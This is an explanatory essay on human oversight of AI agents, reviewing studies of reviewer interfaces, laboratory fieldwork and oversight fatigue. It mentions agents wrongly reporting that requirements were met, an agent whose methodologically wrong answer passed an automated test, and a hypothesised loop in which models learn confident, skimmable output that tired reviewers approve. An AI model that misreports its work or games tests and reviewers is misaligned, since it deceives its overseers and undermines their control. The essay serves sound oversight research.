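A sensible approach is only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose an agent chooses a sensible approach 95% of the time and carries out each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time. If a bad approach or a single failed step spoils the answer, the agent is right about 57% of the time. A reviewer who confirms that the approach was sensible should raise that estimate only to about 60%, because most failures happen while the agent carries out the steps. People had the same difficulty with plans, since they couldn't tell from a sound plan for a trip to Japan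 which itinerary the agent would choose.

Removing the process altogether didn't work well either. People sometimes found the specification confusing because they couldn't see where a fact had come from. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They also used the process to find real errors, such as a check the agent had skipped that they would have made.

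### A combined interface

The third study put the list of requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Each requirement was marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and clicking it took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The participants could search the web, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

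The researchers measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects slightly for sample size. For example, people who caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. The spread was about 62 seconds, so g is roughly −41/62, or −0.65 after the correction. Values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are conventionally called small, medium and large.

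| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the reviewer caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the reviewer missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

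The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, possibly because of its row of green ticks. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so the interface showed one even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

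A study with 12 participants is useful for finding problems but poor at measuring how much a design helps. If a problem affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will encounter it, but reliably detecting an accuracy effect of 0.18 would take roughly 240 people. Of the nine intervals that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, only the one for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and barely. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the new interface didn't greatly improve people's ability to catch errors, even though the researchers prepared its links and labels by hand, avoiding the mistakes that software would make in generating them.

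### Correct results from the wrong method

The Magentic-UI studies were about whether an answer was correct, but in some work the method matters too. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They sat in on meetings, talked to the researchers, and also interviewed people who build and use agents.

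One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The team found the error only when they examined how the agent had produced the number. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." On another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

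Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards. They argue that people can intervene usefully at any of these points only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. In their view, products mostly offer the means to intervene, such as a pause button, without the information users need to decide when to press it.

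Auditing a run takes a lot of reading. In one test, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, probably longer than answering the question by hand.

Passi and Singh recommend that monitoring show a few signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. In their example, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and checked that one line rose as the other fell. This check takes seconds and can reveal that the agent is analysing the wrong data. It wouldn't catch an error that shifts every label by one video frame, which can happen because Python counts from zero and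 MATLAB from one.

In the database job, the employee could compare the number of customers marked "no email" in each database. If the old one has 1,200 and the new one has none, the employee can see the problem without reading the copying script. Someone has to think of this check in advance, which is also the main difficulty with steering. The laboratory team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. With short instructions, the agent had to work out more of the method itself and did slightly worse in one small experiment. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and they could include so much of the solution that the scientists had already done the difficult part themselves.

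The fieldwork best supports the claims about auditing, because the team normally inspected runs after they had finished and didn't watch agents continuously. The fly-leg plot shows what a monitor could display, but not that such a display helps someone intervene in time. A few cases from one laboratory also can't show how common these errors are.

Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an output to see how the agent produced it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface had similar links, but its users caught no more errors, which is a reason to test the proposal before relying on it. Passi and Singh also recommend steps for organisations that don't depend on a better display. These are securing access to an agent's records before adopting the agent, deciding who can halt a run or withdraw the agent's permissions, and giving those people time for the work.

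### Whether supervising agents wears people down

People might also get worse at supervising agents the more they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents have this effect. (Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two papers aren't independent.) Someone who approves a long series of routine actions stops looking closely. They also stop doing the underlying work, and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake or take over. The cases that need a person are rare and unusual, and by then the person is poorly prepared to handle them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

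Training could make human oversight less reliable. If developers train models to treat users' approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, models will learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility but don't document a case of it.

Their argument draws on evidence from three kinds of system, and the evidence about agents is the thinnest. They cite research finding that experienced developers trusted an agent's plans, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became mentally distant from the code they were reviewing. They also cite a blog post and a forum post that describe approving an agent's work as tedious. These sources support the claim about attention, as does Anthropic's August study, in which people's catch rate fell over long sessions. The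 cited sources don't show that anyone lost skill over months of supervising an agent.

Most recent evidence on how AI affects thinking skills comes from studies of chatbot users. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model, and a review of research on students linked heavy reliance on AI dialogue systems to poorer critical thinking. These findings may not apply to people who oversee agents, because writing an essay with help differs from supervising a database migration. Brain activity during a task also doesn't measure what a person can do later without help.

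The evidence that skill fades with disuse is strongest for older automation, where operators who moved from active control to passive monitoring lost track of what the system was doing. The same seems likely to happen to an engineer who stops writing migrations, but how quickly is unclear because agents differ from older machines. It could help that an engineer can ask an agent to explain its actions and can often test its work before using it. But an agent also produces far more to read and can fail in many more ways, which could make the problem worse.

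Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and keep track of. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often partly supports the objection, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But it doesn't show whether those users could still do the work themselves.

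### Remedies and whether anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six categories. In the database job, they might look like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The employee writes down how many recipients they expect before seeing the agent's list |
| Choosing what to review | The agent finishes copying, then shows all the changes together |
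| Measuring the reviewer | Software plants a known error and records whether the employee catches it |
| Training and practice | Engineers regularly carry out a migration without an agent |
| Scheduling | Colleagues take turns supervising long runs, with breaks |
| Role design | The reviewer's performance rating doesn't depend on finishing quickly |

Mitchell and colleagues list these methods but didn't test them, and they call for other researchers to design and evaluate them. Two of their suggestions are new: checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

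Evidence from other settings supports some of the older ideas. Making people think before they see an AI system's recommendation can reduce over-reliance on it, although people may like such systems less. It isn't clear that this would still work on a reviewer's fiftieth approval of the day. Measuring reviewers also has drawbacks. An employer could use the data to rate staff, and staff who know their reviews are timed could wait before clicking.

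Planting errors is a promising method because it directly measures whether a reviewer notices problems. Anthropic's August study used it to estimate the catch rate, but didn't test whether it makes people more careful. It might, because reviewers rarely see genuine errors. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a person who reviews 60 calls per job will see a harmful one in about one job out of 17. One planted error per job would give them regular practice at finding errors. A fair test would plant errors for a randomly chosen half of a group of reviewers and compare how many genuine errors each half catches over several months. It would also have to count the legitimate calls that each half refuses, since expecting planted errors may make reviewers too suspicious.
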